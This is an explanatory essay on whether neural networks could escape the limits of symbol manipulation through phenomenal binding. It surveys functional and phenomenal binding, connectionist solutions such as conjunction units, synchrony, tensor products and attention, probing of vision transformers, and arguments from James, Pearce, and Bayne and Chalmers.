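# Whether neural networks could escape the limits of symbol manipulation through phenomenal binding

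## What is the suggestion, and what do its terms mean?

Phenomenal binding is the joining of several contents, such as colours, shapes and sounds, into one experience that one subject has at one time. It puzzles philosophers of mind and neuroscientists because the brain processes colour, shape and sound in different regions, yet the person seems to have a single experience. Some writers hold that manipulating symbols, which is what digital computers do, can never produce such an experience. Brains apparently do produce it, and brains are networks of neurons, so perhaps neural networks can do something that symbol manipulation cannot. The suggestion is hard to assess in this form because "binding", "symbol manipulation", "neural network" and "do something" each have more than one meaning.

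### Two kinds of binding

Suppose a woman looks at a red square beside a blue circle while a tone sounds. If someone asks her which shape is red, she says the square. To answer correctly, she needs some process that keeps red with square and blue with circle. Functional binding is this keeping track, in processing and behaviour, of which features belong to which object, whether or not anyone experiences anything. A camera with the right software could do this. But the woman also experiences the two colours, the two shapes and the tone together, in one experience rather than in separate visual and auditory ones. This togetherness is phenomenal binding, and it is much less clear what a camera would need in order to have it.

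Researchers have often used "the binding problem" for two different things, which Revonsuo (1999), in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, tries to distinguish. He uses "stimulus-related binding" for any neural processing that represents the unity of an outside object, and "consciousness-related binding" for the brain's construction of the unified things we experience. He argues that either can occur without the other. In anaesthetised animals, neurons synchronise their firing in response to whole objects, but this synchrony cannot reflect unity in the animals' experience because they are unconscious. Conversely, a viewer who correctly fuses a random-dot stereogram sees a solid three-dimensional object, although the stimulus is only black dots scattered on a flat surface. Dreams are also full of unified objects that correspond to no outside stimulus.

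Revonsuo credits one earlier author, John Smythies, with drawing this distinction clearly. Smythies saw no difficulty in how neural networks represent the fact that there is one object "out there", but he thought that how the brain constructs the object as experienced was "another matter altogether". Stimulus-related binding is only part of functional binding, since people also keep features together for objects they remember.

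Phenomenal unity also comes in more than one kind. Revonsuo separates the local unity of an object, whose features we experience together in one place, from the global unity of everything we experience at a moment. The redness and squareness of the square have local unity, while the square, the circle and the tone together have global unity. Brain damage can spare much of one while severely impairing the other. A patient with Balint's syndrome may see a butterfly and recognise it as a swallowtail, yet be unable to point at it or describe where it is. Healthy people with too little time to attend to a display sometimes report a combination of colour and shape that was not in it. Someone who reports a blue square in this way has got the functional binding wrong, but her experience of the blue square may be as unified as any other.

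Confusion also arises because people describe binding at different levels. Revonsuo lists the phenomenal level (what the experience contains), the level of neural mechanisms and the level of cognitive mechanisms. He gives the example of the neuroscientists Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who described the binding problem as how neurons in many visual areas temporarily become active as a unit. The philosopher John Searle objected that this was one possible way of solving the problem, not the problem itself. The suggestion about neural networks starts from a fact at the phenomenal level and ends with a claim about computation, so it has to cross these levels.

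Recent papers address both functional and phenomenal binding. In *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues address functional binding by proposing a score for how well vision networks represent features as belonging to the same object. In *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025) ask how tiny units of information, like the "pixels" of a visual scene, combine into one large-scale experience. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) grants that feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input towards output, can combine information, but holds that phenomenal binding is different. Terminology also varies. *Reasoning about conscious experience with axiomatic and graphical mathematics* (2021) reserves "combination problem" for phenomenal unity and uses "segregation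 problem" for our ability to pick out distinct contents within the whole.

### Turing machines and connectionist networks

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of manipulating discrete symbols step by step according to rules. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Harnad (1994), in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation*, sums up computation in this sense as the manipulation of symbol tokens on the basis of their shapes, so the rules take no account of what the symbols mean.

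Suppose a Turing machine's tape describes the scene with the square and the circle as R S B C, for "red square, blue circle", and the machine has to name the colour of the square. Six rules are enough. In the starting state, the machine enters a "red" state if it reads R or a "blue" state if it reads B, and moves one cell right. In either colour state, it moves right and returns to the starting state if it reads C, or prints the colour and stops if it reads S. The same rules give the correct answer for B C R S, or for a blue square and a red circle. So a trivial Turing machine can do functional binding for this scene, though hardly anyone would suppose that it sees the square.

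Alan Turing also showed that a single universal machine can do the work of any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine on its tape. Ordinary computers are universal in this way, apart from their limited memory. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute every function that a person could compute by a rote procedure. A function here is a pairing of inputs with outputs, such as descriptions of scenes with names of colours. The philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990) explain in *Could a machine think?* that the thesis has no formal proof because "rote procedure" is an intuitive notion. The evidence for the thesis is that mathematicians who independently tried to make the notion exact arrived at equivalent definitions. Since the thesis concerns rote procedures, it leaves open whether some physical processes go beyond what a Turing machine can compute.

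A connectionist network looks quite different. It consists of simple units, each with a number called its activation, and connections, each with a number called its weight. In the description that O'Brien and Opie (1997), in *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness*, give, a unit *j* adds up the activations that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection,

*s*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ,

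and its new activation depends, through a threshold, on this sum and on its present activation. Take a unit with connections from a "red" unit and a "square" unit, both of weight 0.6, and let its threshold be 1. If only one of the two is active, the sum is 0.6 and nothing happens. If both are, the sum is 1.2 and the unit becomes active. Given an input, a whole network typically settles into a stable pattern of activation. A learning rule adjusts the weights over many examples until the network produces the right patterns, and what it has learned ends up spread over all the weights at once.

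A simple network of this kind has trouble with the scene that the Turing machine handled with six rules. A red square and a blue circle activate the units for red, blue, square and circle. A blue square and a red circle would activate the same four, so the "red square" unit just described would come on for both scenes. The talk notes *Variable Binding* use this example, and add that people who work with symbolic systems do not notice the difficulty because assigning a value to a variable is a basic operation on ordinary computers. Anyone who thinks that networks are especially good at binding therefore probably means phenomenal binding.

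### Two senses of "symbol manipulation"

The philosopher David Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, points out that the word "symbol" is ambiguous. In the broad sense, a symbol is any computational token, the smallest item that a system's rules operate on, whether or not it represents anything. Symbol manipulation in this sense covers every rule-governed operation on tokens, including those in a neural network, where the tokens are units and connections. More often, "symbol" means a token that also represents something. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, insisted that a symbol must designate something. Symbol manipulation in this narrow sense covers only operations on tokens that represent, such as the item ELEPHANT in a program that stores facts about elephants, or the R and S on the tape above.

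Most connectionist networks fall outside the narrow sense. They represent an elephant with a pattern of activation over many units, and their rules apply to the units rather than to the pattern. Chalmers calls a system subsymbolic when its rules operate below the level at which it represents things. A programmer can relabel ELEPHANT as APPLE throughout a symbolic program without changing how it runs, because the label is arbitrary, but swapping the patterns that represent elephant and dog in a trained network stops it from working properly.

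Chalmers argues that storing ELEPHANT as a string of bits does not make a program subsymbolic by this standard, because the bits always move together as a chunk and have no separate effects, whereas each active unit in a network has its own. He also warns against classifying a system by its hardware. A network with exactly one unit per concept is symbolic in the narrow sense, and a Turing machine can run a subsymbolic network unit by unit. Nearly all connectionist models are programs on conventional computers.

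### The argument

With these terms in hand, the suggestion becomes an argument:

1. Human experience is phenomenally bound.
2. Symbol manipulation cannot produce phenomenal binding.
3. Human brains are neural networks, and they do produce phenomenal binding.
4. Therefore neural networks can do something that symbol manipulation cannot.

Not everyone grants premise 1. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that consciousness is much less unified than we believe. Qualia Computing's blog post *Phenomenal Binding is incompatible with the Computational Theory of Mind* (2015), whose title amounts to premise 2, accepts this but objects that Dennett and most of his followers go further and treat the unity as an illusion. The post connects the illusion view to functionalism, which holds that causal organisation fixes mental states regardless of the material. It argues that functionalism gives no reason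 to predict a unified consciousness, so functionalists have to explain the unity away.

The scope of premise 2 depends on the sense of "symbol manipulation". In the broad sense, the premise rules out every system that runs on tokens and rules, including connectionist networks. In the narrow sense, it does not rule out subsymbolic networks, but its defender must then explain why tokens can bind if they represent nothing but not if they represent something.

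"Neural network" also changes its meaning during the argument. In premise 3 it refers to an organ, with about 10¹¹ neurons and all their chemistry and electrical activity, but in the conclusion it refers to a kind of computation that engineers can carry out in silicon. The brain might bind because of something that the mathematics of units and weights leaves out, just as a wooden chair floats because it is made of wood, not because it is a chair. The argument therefore needs an additional premise that brains bind because of the network organisation they share with connectionist systems.

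### Three readings of the conclusion

Even with that premise added, "can do something that symbol manipulation cannot" could mean any of the following:

- **(a) More functions.** Neural networks compute functions that no Turing machine can compute. The usual name for this is super-Turing computation.
- **(b) The same functions, more cheaply.** Neural networks compute nothing new, but they need less time or less hardware.
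- **(c) An experience.** Neural networks have, or can have, a bound experience that running a program does not guarantee.

Reading (a) raises a mathematical question about a precisely defined class of networks and a physical question about whether such networks could exist. Reading (b) also concerns things one can count or measure. Churchland and Churchland defend a view close to it. They accept that a suitably programmed computer could in principle reproduce a person's whole pattern of responses, and they attribute the brain's advantage to its architecture. They point out that the retina delivers almost a million signals at once to the next stage of processing, whereas a desktop computer of 1990 took in 8, 16 or 32 elements at a time.

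*We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church Turing Thesis* distinguishes computational formalisms by their expressive power, meaning which processes and structures one can represent in them. Its title sounds like a defence of (a), but the paper grants that these formalisms do not differ in which functions they can compute.

Reading (c) is a different kind of claim, because theorems about computability compare machines by the functions they compute. A lookup table could list every possible scene of two coloured shapes, with the colour of the square in each. It would compute the same function as the six-rule Turing machine and match the woman's answers, but that doesn't settle whether it has an experience. Hoel uses lookup tables as his standard example of a system with minimal potential for consciousness, however intelligently it behaves. A functionalist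 can agree, since functionalism concerns a system's internal causal organisation as well as its inputs and outputs. A network could therefore satisfy (a) without experiencing anything, or (c) without computing anything new.

### Who defends it?

No single author appears to have published the whole argument. Its parts come from people with different aims, several of whom would reject the conclusion.

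O'Brien and Opie come closest to the suggestion, because they contrast symbols and networks with respect to consciousness, but their argument does not rest on the unity of experience. One of their headings reads "Why Classicism Can't, But Connectionism Can", where classicism is the theory that human thought is symbol manipulation in the narrow sense. They argue that connectionism can support a theory that identifies conscious experience with the brain's explicit representations, meaning information encoded in physically distinct objects. Classicism cannot, on their view, because it needs a huge number of explicit symbols at work unconsciously. A connectionist can assign the unconscious work to the network's weights, so the stable patterns of activation can match the contents of experience.

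Other writers supply smaller parts of the suggestion. Churchland and Churchland say that rule-governed symbol manipulation is not a brain-like network's basic mode of operation, and they use this to defend such networks against Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, also seeks an answer to Searle in architectures that resemble the brain's physical structure.

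The writers who argue hardest for premise 2 tend not to look to connectionist networks for the solution. David Pearce denies that such networks bind any more than digital computers do, and in *Non-Materialist Physicalism* he writes that neither classical nor quantum physics seems to allow separate neuronal "micro-experiences" to join into one. *Binding Problem*, a wiki article from the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), holds that the conscious part of the brain can't be described in conventional computational terms, but it attributes this to the brain's electromagnetic field and treats the neurons' own computing as an unconscious shell around the conscious part. Feldman (2016), in *Mysteries of Visual Experience*, finds the obstacle in neural computation itself. He argues that, on the standard theory, the brain has far too few neurons to compute what we experience as vision.

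## How do networks keep track of which features go together?

The six-rule Turing machine needs almost nothing extra for functional binding, because R is next to S on its tape. A network of feature detectors has no equivalent of "next to", so functional binding is harder for the network. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to give networks this ability, which symbolic programs have from the start.

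### Rosenblatt's problem

In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) credit Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early trainable network called the perceptron, with first pointing out a simple form of the problem in 1961. Suppose a network has detectors for red, blue, square and circle, and each outputs 1 if its feature is present anywhere in the scene and 0 otherwise. A red square and a blue circle together contain all four features, so the detectors output (1, 1, 1, 1). A red circle and a blue square together give the same output. The later layers of the network receive only these four numbers, so they have to respond to both scenes in the same way, however many layers there are and however long someone trains them.

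Position detectors alone do not indicate which features go together. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* (Velik, 2012) describes six neurons, one each for two shapes, two colours, and an upper and a lower position. A yellow triangle above a blue square activates all six, and so does a blue triangle above a yellow square.

A symbolic program avoids the problem by storing a table with one row per object:

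| Object | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | square |
| 2 | blue | circle |

For the other scene, the program swaps the two entries in the last column. To find the colour of the square, it searches the shape column for "square" and reads the colour in the same row, so being in the same row is what binds a colour to a shape. This also works for combinations new to the program, since it can add a row for a green hexagon as easily as any other.

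### One unit for every combination

The simplest remedy is to add units that respond to combinations of features. With units for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, the first scene gives (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second gives (0, 1, 1, 0). The brain seems to do some of this. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, notes that many neurons in the visual cortex code for combinations, such as a line that is both red and vertical.

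The problem with giving each combination of features its own unit is the number of units required. If objects have 5 features and each feature can take 10 values, 5 × 10 = 50 units can detect every feature value, but covering every combination takes 10⁵ = 100,000 units. A sixth feature would require 10 more units to detect its values, but 900,000 more to cover the combinations. A compromise is to use a unit for each pair of values from different features. Five features form 10 pairs, each with 100 combinations of values, so this takes 1,000 units. These units would distinguish Rosenblatt's two scenes, but different crowded scenes can still activate the same units when their objects share features.

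Researchers disagree about whether the brain has enough neurons to dedicate some to each combination of features. Roelfsema holds that there are more possible combinations than neurons in the visual brain. But Velik reports that the neuroscientists Geoffrey Ghose and John Maunsell estimated how many neurons all distinguishable visual perceptions would require, and concluded that the explosion in combinations is not really a problem. Learning would still be difficult, because a network that acquired such specific connections from experience would need examples of every combination. Many of its units might then stay silent for decades before their combination came up again.

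### Synchronous firing

Another proposal uses the timing of neural activity. Suppose the red and square units fire together at 0, 20 and 40 milliseconds, while the blue and circle units fire together at 10, 30 and 50. All four units are active, as before, but their timing shows which features belong together. For the other scene, red fires with circle and blue with square. This requires no new units and works for combinations the network has never processed.

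Early recordings were encouraging. Neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats synchronised more strongly when responding to one long bar of light than to two short ones. Some researchers later proposed that synchrony is also the basis of unified experience, which is a separate claim.

Goldfarb and Treisman (2013), in *Counting Multidimensional Objects*, pointed out a logical problem with using timing to bind features when objects share them. If a display contains a red X, a green X and a red O, the unit for red has to fire in time with the units for the locations of the red X and the red O. The unit for X has to fire in time with the units for the locations of both Xs. All three locations then share one rhythm, so the timing no longer shows whether the O is red or green.

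People have trouble with the same displays. Goldfarb and Treisman asked participants whether a display contained more Xs or more red items. Participants answered more slowly when only some of the Xs were red than when all or none were. Goldfarb and Sabah (2015), in *Multidimensional representation of objects*, repeated the experiment with twelve students, who compared the number of As with the number of red letters in five-letter strings. The students took about 3.4 seconds on average when no A was red and 3.8 seconds when only some were. The effect depended on which letters the task grouped together as targets. When a capital A and a small a both counted, students answered faster if both were red than if only one was, even though the two letters have different shapes.

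Goldfarb and Treisman took the slowdown as possible evidence for synchrony. People might synchronise the colour with its places first and then the letter with its places, which would take extra time. But a mechanism that attends to one group and then the other would presumably be slow for the same reason, so the response times do not favour synchrony over this alternative.

Recordings from neurons are stronger evidence against binding by synchrony. Fast "gamma" synchrony, at roughly 30 to 80 cycles per second, disappears between neurons more than a few millimetres apart. Roelfsema points out that the neurons in the human primary visual cortex that represent a giraffe's head and its legs can be centimetres apart. He also describes a direct test in which monkeys mentally traced a curve from a fixation point to its far end while ignoring a second curve. They had to group the pieces of the first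 curve and keep them separate from the second. The neurons showed no gamma synchrony. Only one monkey showed slower synchrony, with correlations of about 0.01, and it was just as strong between neurons responding to different curves as between neurons responding to the same curve. Both monkeys could do the task, so something else probably grouped the pieces.

### Tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced a mathematical solution in 1990. In his scheme, the network represents each colour and shape as a vector, or list of numbers. To bind a colour to a shape, it multiplies each number in the colour's vector by each number in the shape's vector. The results form a matrix called the "tensor product" of the two vectors. The network then adds the matrices for all the objects in the scene.

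Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). With rows for colours and columns for shapes, the two scenes become:

```
red square + blue circle        red circle + blue square

        1  0                            0  1
        0  1                            1  0
```

The matrices differ, so the later layers can now tell the scenes apart. To find the shape of the red object, the network multiplies the red vector by the matrix. This gives (1, 0), or square, for the first scene and (0, 1), or circle, for the second.

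With these vectors, the four entries are the same as the four conjunction units. The method goes beyond those units when each feature is spread across both numbers in its vector. Let red and square both be (1, 1), and blue and circle both be (1, −1). The first scene then has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the second has (2, 0) and (0, −2). No single entry stands for "red square" any more, but multiplying by the red vector still recovers the red object's shape. It gives (2, 2), twice the vector for square, in the first scene and (2, −2), twice the vector for circle, in the second. This is subsymbolic binding in Chalmers's sense, because the rules apply to individual numbers while only the whole pattern has meaning.

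Multiplying all the features together would bring back the large numbers, since the product of five vectors of length 10 has 100,000 entries. Greff and colleagues describe a way to use the same operation that needs fewer entries, in which the network binds each object's whole description to a "role", such as first object or second object. If a description takes 50 numbers and there are four roles, each a vector of length 4, the result is a matrix with only 200 entries that holds up to four objects. People can apparently keep only three to nine objects in working memory, so a small number of roles may be enough. If each role vector has a single 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, every object gets its own "slot" in the matrix, which then works like the earlier two-row table but is built out of units and weights.

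### Attention

A network can also avoid (1, 1, 1, 1) by processing one object at a time. When it attends to the left of the scene, its detectors give (1, 0, 1, 0) for the red square. When it moves to the right, they give (0, 1, 0, 1) for the blue circle. Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed around 1980 that people do something like this, with attention acting as a spotlight that joins the features at one location before moving to the next. This takes time, and the network has to keep some memory of the objects it has already processed.

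The proposal predicts that people will mix up features when they cannot attend properly. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this by briefly showing people two digits with a few coloured letters between them. The participants' main task was to report the digits, and the letters came second. Some reported a brown T when the display had contained a blue T and a brown R. They had registered the features correctly but combined them wrongly. Roelfsema found the same kind of error in OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which drew a red zebra and a blue giraffe when he had asked for a blue zebra and a red giraffe.

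Roelfsema thinks the brain marks the attended object by making the neurons for its features fire faster, in several areas at once. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* supports this view with a network model in which the same feedback mechanism produces both attention and binding. Feedback also seems to matter in the human brain. People can follow rapid changes in an object's colour and orientation, but the fastest rate they can follow is about ten times lower when the two features are in separate places. In *Neural limits of temporal feature binding in human visual cortex*, Schönemann, Merkel and colleagues (2026) measured the brain's magnetic responses to such changes. They conclude that binding colour to orientation requires recurrent activity in early visual areas at about 120 milliseconds, which is later than a single forward pass of signals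 would need.

### A grouping task that defeats simple networks

Binding colours to shapes assumes that the parts of each object have already been grouped together, which can also be hard. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked whether a perceptron could detect if a black figure on a white grid is connected (all in one piece). A perceptron has a set of detectors, each of which takes input from some points of the grid. The perceptron outputs yes if the weighted sum of the detectors' outputs exceeds a threshold. Its order is the largest number of points that any one detector uses. Minsky and Papert proved that no fixed order is enough to detect connectedness on grids of every size.

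The argument is easiest to follow if each detector sees only a small neighbourhood. It uses a figure made of three long parallel lines, with a short stroke at each end that joins either the top two lines or the bottom two. If both strokes join the same two lines, the third is left over and the figure is disconnected. If one stroke joins the top two and the other joins the bottom two, the figure is connected.

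With both strokes at the top, the perceptron's sum must be below the threshold. Moving only the left stroke down connects the figure, so it must raise the sum by some amount *L* that takes it over the threshold. Moving only the right stroke down must likewise raise the sum by a sufficient amount *R*. Because no detector covers both ends, moving both strokes down raises the sum by *L* + *R*, which takes it even further over the threshold. Any weights that classify the first three arrangements correctly will therefore classify this one as connected, even though the figure is in two pieces.

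A short program can easily check whether a figure is connected. It marks one black point, then keeps marking black points next to marked ones until it finds no more. If any black point is still unmarked, the figure is disconnected. The program stays the same length for any size of grid, although a larger figure takes more steps.

The theorem applies to perceptrons with one layer of detectors and one weighted sum, not to all networks. A network with feedback can carry out the same procedure by passing activity from each point to its neighbours. The monkeys that traced curves may have done something similar. On Roelfsema's account, faster firing spreads through the neurons that represent an object until attention has reached every part of it. The brain seems to solve this problem through a series of steps that a simple parallel network can't carry out in a single pass.

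### Does the brain have a binding problem at all?

All this assumes that the brain starts with separate features. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that this assumption is false and the binding problem may be an artefact of it. On the traditional picture, one visual area handles colour and another handles motion, and something then has to put the results together. Scholte and de Haan review evidence that areas and neurons respond to several features at once. Optical imaging of ferret visual cortex, for example, showed that different combinations of orientation, length, direction and speed could activate the same groups of neurons. They say that earlier studies found specialised areas partly because they tested one feature at a time. Their own study of stroke patients found no reliable link between particular visual deficits and damage to the areas supposedly responsible.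 They also cite the success of deep neural networks, which recognise objects without a separate binding step.

However, Rosenblatt's problem depends on what the units code for, not where they are. Neurons for colour and neurons for shape could sit side by side in every visual area and still give (1, 1, 1, 1) for both scenes. At the Vision Sciences Society's 2026 symposium *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu reported brain-imaging results that suggest something like this. They could read both colour and form from nearly every region of the human ventral pathway, which handles object recognition, but the regions generally carried information about the two features separately rather than about particular combinations. In artificial networks for object recognition, by contrast, later layers increasingly coded for combinations. If these findings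 are right, the success of such networks is weak evidence about how people bind features.

Roelfsema and Serre (2026), in *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision*, replied that seeing coherent objects generally does require binding across separate feature maps. Scholte and de Haan (2026) conceded less in their answer than one might expect, but they did narrow the disagreement. They say that parts of the visual cortex are specialised but not isolated from one another, and that in natural scenes the usual combinations of features can be read directly from overlapping populations of neurons. A hand has a typical outline, texture and colour, so recognising one needs no extra step. The brain does need attention, grouping and feedback to work out *whose* hand it is, to recognise partly hidden objects, and to perform tasks that explicitly involve relations. A red square beside a blue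 circle surely belongs with these harder cases, since squares have no typical colour in nature. Both sides therefore accept that the brain has to bind features in such cases, but they disagree about how often it has to do so.

Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, objects that people sometimes bind features wrongly in systematic ways. In one illusion, the red dots in the middle of a display drift one way and the green dots the other way, while at the edges the pairing is reversed. People who look near the middle can see all the red dots drifting together, because the pairing in the middle carries over to the edges. In another, a pattern changes colour halfway through each rotation, so it spends equal time in each colour whichever way it turns, but observers say it is mostly green while it turns clockwise.

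Arnold also argues that the stroke study undermines its authors' view, since it linked poor motion perception to damage in two particular regions. This is weaker evidence than the illusions, because Arnold himself describes these regions as integrating visual information, whereas Scholte and de Haan's claim was about areas that supposedly specialise in a single feature. The illusions show that the visual system can register the right colours and motions but still pair them wrongly, which is all that a functional binding problem requires.

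### What current vision networks represent

In their 2020 survey, Greff and colleagues described the binding problem as a general limitation of the neural networks of the time. They blamed it for the networks' poor performance on new combinations of familiar things. In their view, a network has to separate its input into objects, keep each object's features separate from the others', and combine the objects into larger structures, and existing networks did none of these flexibly enough. They hoped that networks could learn to process "symbol-like" items without a separate symbolic program. This is close to the reverse of the suggestion that networks escape the limits of symbols, because they wanted networks to gain abilities that symbolic systems have by design.

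The errors persisted as networks grew. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) studied models that combine images with text, including GPT-4V. These models could describe complicated photographs but failed at counting, locating objects and simple visual analogies. The paper attributes many of these failures to interference between objects that share the same representational resources, and compares them to the mistakes people make when they see something too briefly to attend to each object in turn.

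Wrong answers do not reveal whether a network never had the information or had it and failed to use it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, separate these by measuring what a network's internal representation contains. They write *F* for the list of features present in a scene, *O* for the list of objects present, and *Z* for the representation. The binding information in *Z* is

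*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*),

where *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone looks at *Z*, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is what remains afterwards. Suppose Rosenblatt's two scenes are the only possible ones and equally likely. *F* is the same for both, so it leaves one bit of uncertainty about *O*, and this bit is exactly what (1, 1, 1, 1) lacks.

Huang and colleagues tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch, plus one summary token for the whole image. Each test image contained 18 non-overlapping coloured shapes from a set of 64. The researchers trained small programs, called probes, to work out from the tokens of a network named DINOv2 which of the 64 objects were present. *H*(*O*) was 39.9 bits for the test images. The best probe for the summary token recovered 19.4 of these bits (48.5%),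 and a different kind of probe recovered 36.8 (92.2%) from the full set of patch tokens.

The details resemble the older solutions. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers from the summary token, recovered almost nothing beyond what could be inferred from the features alone (0.8%). A quadratic probe, which can also multiply those numbers together, recovered 37.9%. Much of what it used was a colour part multiplied by a shape part, roughly as in Smolensky's tensor products. When the probe of the patch tokens was tested on an object in the image, it nearly always gave most weight to the object's patch. The patches therefore work somewhat like the rows of the table, with location keeping each colour with its shape.

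These results qualify the 2020 claim, at least for clearly separated shapes. Objects that hide one another are harder. In a test that combined the summary token with an average of the patch tokens, the share of binding information beyond the features fell from 58.7% with little overlap to 45.0% with a lot. Huang and colleagues also warn that a probe may find information that the network never uses. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, proposes a behavioural test of whether the network uses it, a benchmark based on Rosenblatt's example, with pairs of images whose identical features are bound into different objects.

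### From functional to phenomenal binding

All of these methods are ordinary computation. A Turing machine could follow the rules for conjunction units, firing times, tensor products or a moving spotlight, and anyone who checks the matrices above on paper has carried out Smolensky's binding operation. The calculation keeps red with square, but it gives us no reason to think that the paper sees anything. If a transformer does the same calculation much faster and with many more numbers, it can bind functionally, but we still need some other reason to think that it has an experience. Greff and colleagues mention in a footnote that "binding problem" can also mean the question of how a single experience arises from distributed processing, which they leave aside.

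## Why would separate processors not add up to one experience?

A network that correctly pairs red with square may still consist only of separate units, each responding to its own few inputs. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James gives the classic reason for doubting that such units could share one experience. He imagines twelve men who are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether they stand in a row or crowd together, and however hard each man thinks of his word, there are twelve thoughts of single words but no thought of the whole sentence.

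James, an American psychologist and philosopher, aimed this example at the "mind-stuff" theory, which holds that minds consist of tiny bits of feeling much as bodies consist of atoms. He objected that things do not sum themselves. They add up only for someone who considers them together, or in their effects on something else, as when several forces pull on one body. Feelings have nothing outside them to combine them in this way. If a hundred feelings did lead to a feeling of the whole group, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, perhaps caused by the others but not made up of them.

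Unlike neurons, which constantly exchange signals, the twelve men in James's example do not talk to one another. If each man whispered his own word and all the words he had heard to the next, the last man would know the whole sentence and could think it, but only he would have the thought. For the brain to work this way, it would need a master cell that receives everything. James rejected this idea because anatomists had found no such cell and because a cell is itself made of many molecules, so the same question would arise inside it. In both the brain and a connectionist network, many parts each receive only a fraction of the information.

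### Pearce's four steps

David Pearce's case against digital minds restates this worry in terms of physics. Vinding (2021), in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, interviewed Pearce and reduced his case to four steps, which Pearce accepted. In slightly expanded form, they are:

1. Human experience is unified.
2. The mind is identical with something physical, and is not an extra thing that the physical world produces.
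3. So the physical state that is the mind must itself be unified.
4. No collection of classical parts is unified in the required way. Only a quantum coherent state could be.

A classical part is one with its own definite state at its own place, such as a billiard ball or a bit in a computer's memory. Vinding illustrates the last step with lighthouses that exchange flashes over hundreds of kilometres. With enough lighthouses, the flashes could carry out any computation a laptop can. He finds it hard to believe that this would give the lighthouses a single mind, and he cannot see where among the flashes that mind would be.

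Pearce also uses a thought experiment to argue that the parts would not add up to one experience even if each were conscious. Suppose each 1 and 0 in a running computer is a tiny "pixel" of experience, and the program runs as before. Pearce says the machine, which he calls a "micro-experiential zombie", would contain a vast number of pixels but no subject that experiences them together. Faster processors or more complicated code would not make the pixels blend. The thought experiment separates binding from the "hard problem" of consciousness, as Percy and Gómez-Emilsson also do. The hard problem is why a function should come with experience at all, while the phenomenal binding problem is why it should come with one complex experience instead of many scattered ones.

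Pearce draws the same conclusion about connectionist networks, however well connected and well trained they are. The unit that detects red squares by adding two inputs of 0.6 illustrates this. Suppose the "red" unit has a pixel of redness and the "square" unit has a pixel of squareness. When both are active, they activate the detector. It may then have a pixel of its own, but it received only a number, and the first two pixels are as separate as before. Training would only replace 0.6 with another weight. Percy and Agarwal's *The phenomenal binding problem for neural networks* appeared in *Consciousness and Cognition* in 2026.

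A functionalist has a good answer to the pixel case. She holds that experience belongs to the organisation of a great many bits rather than to single bits, so if the program was conscious before, it still is, and the added pixels are irrelevant. The case is a problem for people who hope to build minds out of conscious atoms, as the mind-stuff theorists did. It counts against functionalism only on the unargued assumption that organisation cannot unify anything.

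Pearce recognizes that his argument also applies to brains. Neurons are separate cells with gaps between them, and he says that a pack of such cells is no more a mind than a computer is, whatever the strengths of the connections. Because he is sure that brains bind, he infers that they are not merely classical, and he conjectures that quantum coherence produces the binding. Someone who trusts ordinary neuroscience more than step 4 can instead conclude that some collections of classical parts bind, since brains bind and are collections of classical parts.

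The suggestion that networks escape the limits of symbols gets no support from step 4, whether the step is true or false. If it is true, connectionist networks fail along with Turing machines, and if it is false, Pearce's argument no longer shows that Turing machines fail. Vinding points out that one can also accept the first three steps, stay undecided about the fourth, and still think it very unlikely that present-day digital computers have unified minds. The same doubt would apply to networks running on those computers.

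### Is experience unified?

In their influential 2003 essay *What Is the Unity of Consciousness?*, the philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers call two experiences phenomenally unified if there is something it is like for a subject to have both together. When a woman sees a red square and hears a tone, there is something it is like to do each, and something it is like to do both at once. This combined experience "subsumes" the other two, which means that having it along with either of them is no different from having it alone. Bayne and Chalmers's "unity thesis" is that a single total experience subsumes all of a subject's experiences at a given time. They find the thesis plausible but do not claim to have proved it.

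The thesis requires more than unity between pairs of experiences. A woman might experience the square together with the tone, and the tone together with an itch, without having any experience that includes all three. Bayne and Chalmers would count this as a failure of unity.

Their account also avoids James's question of how small experiences could add up to a large one, because it starts from the total experience and treats the square and the tone as aspects of it. However, the brain still has many parts, and the account does not specify which physical arrangements come with a total experience. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* criticizes all explanations that appeal to a single encompassing state on these grounds. It also warns against treating unity as one more quality of experience. If an extra feeling of togetherness united the redness with the tone,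 something else would have to unite that feeling with the redness and the tone, and so on without end.

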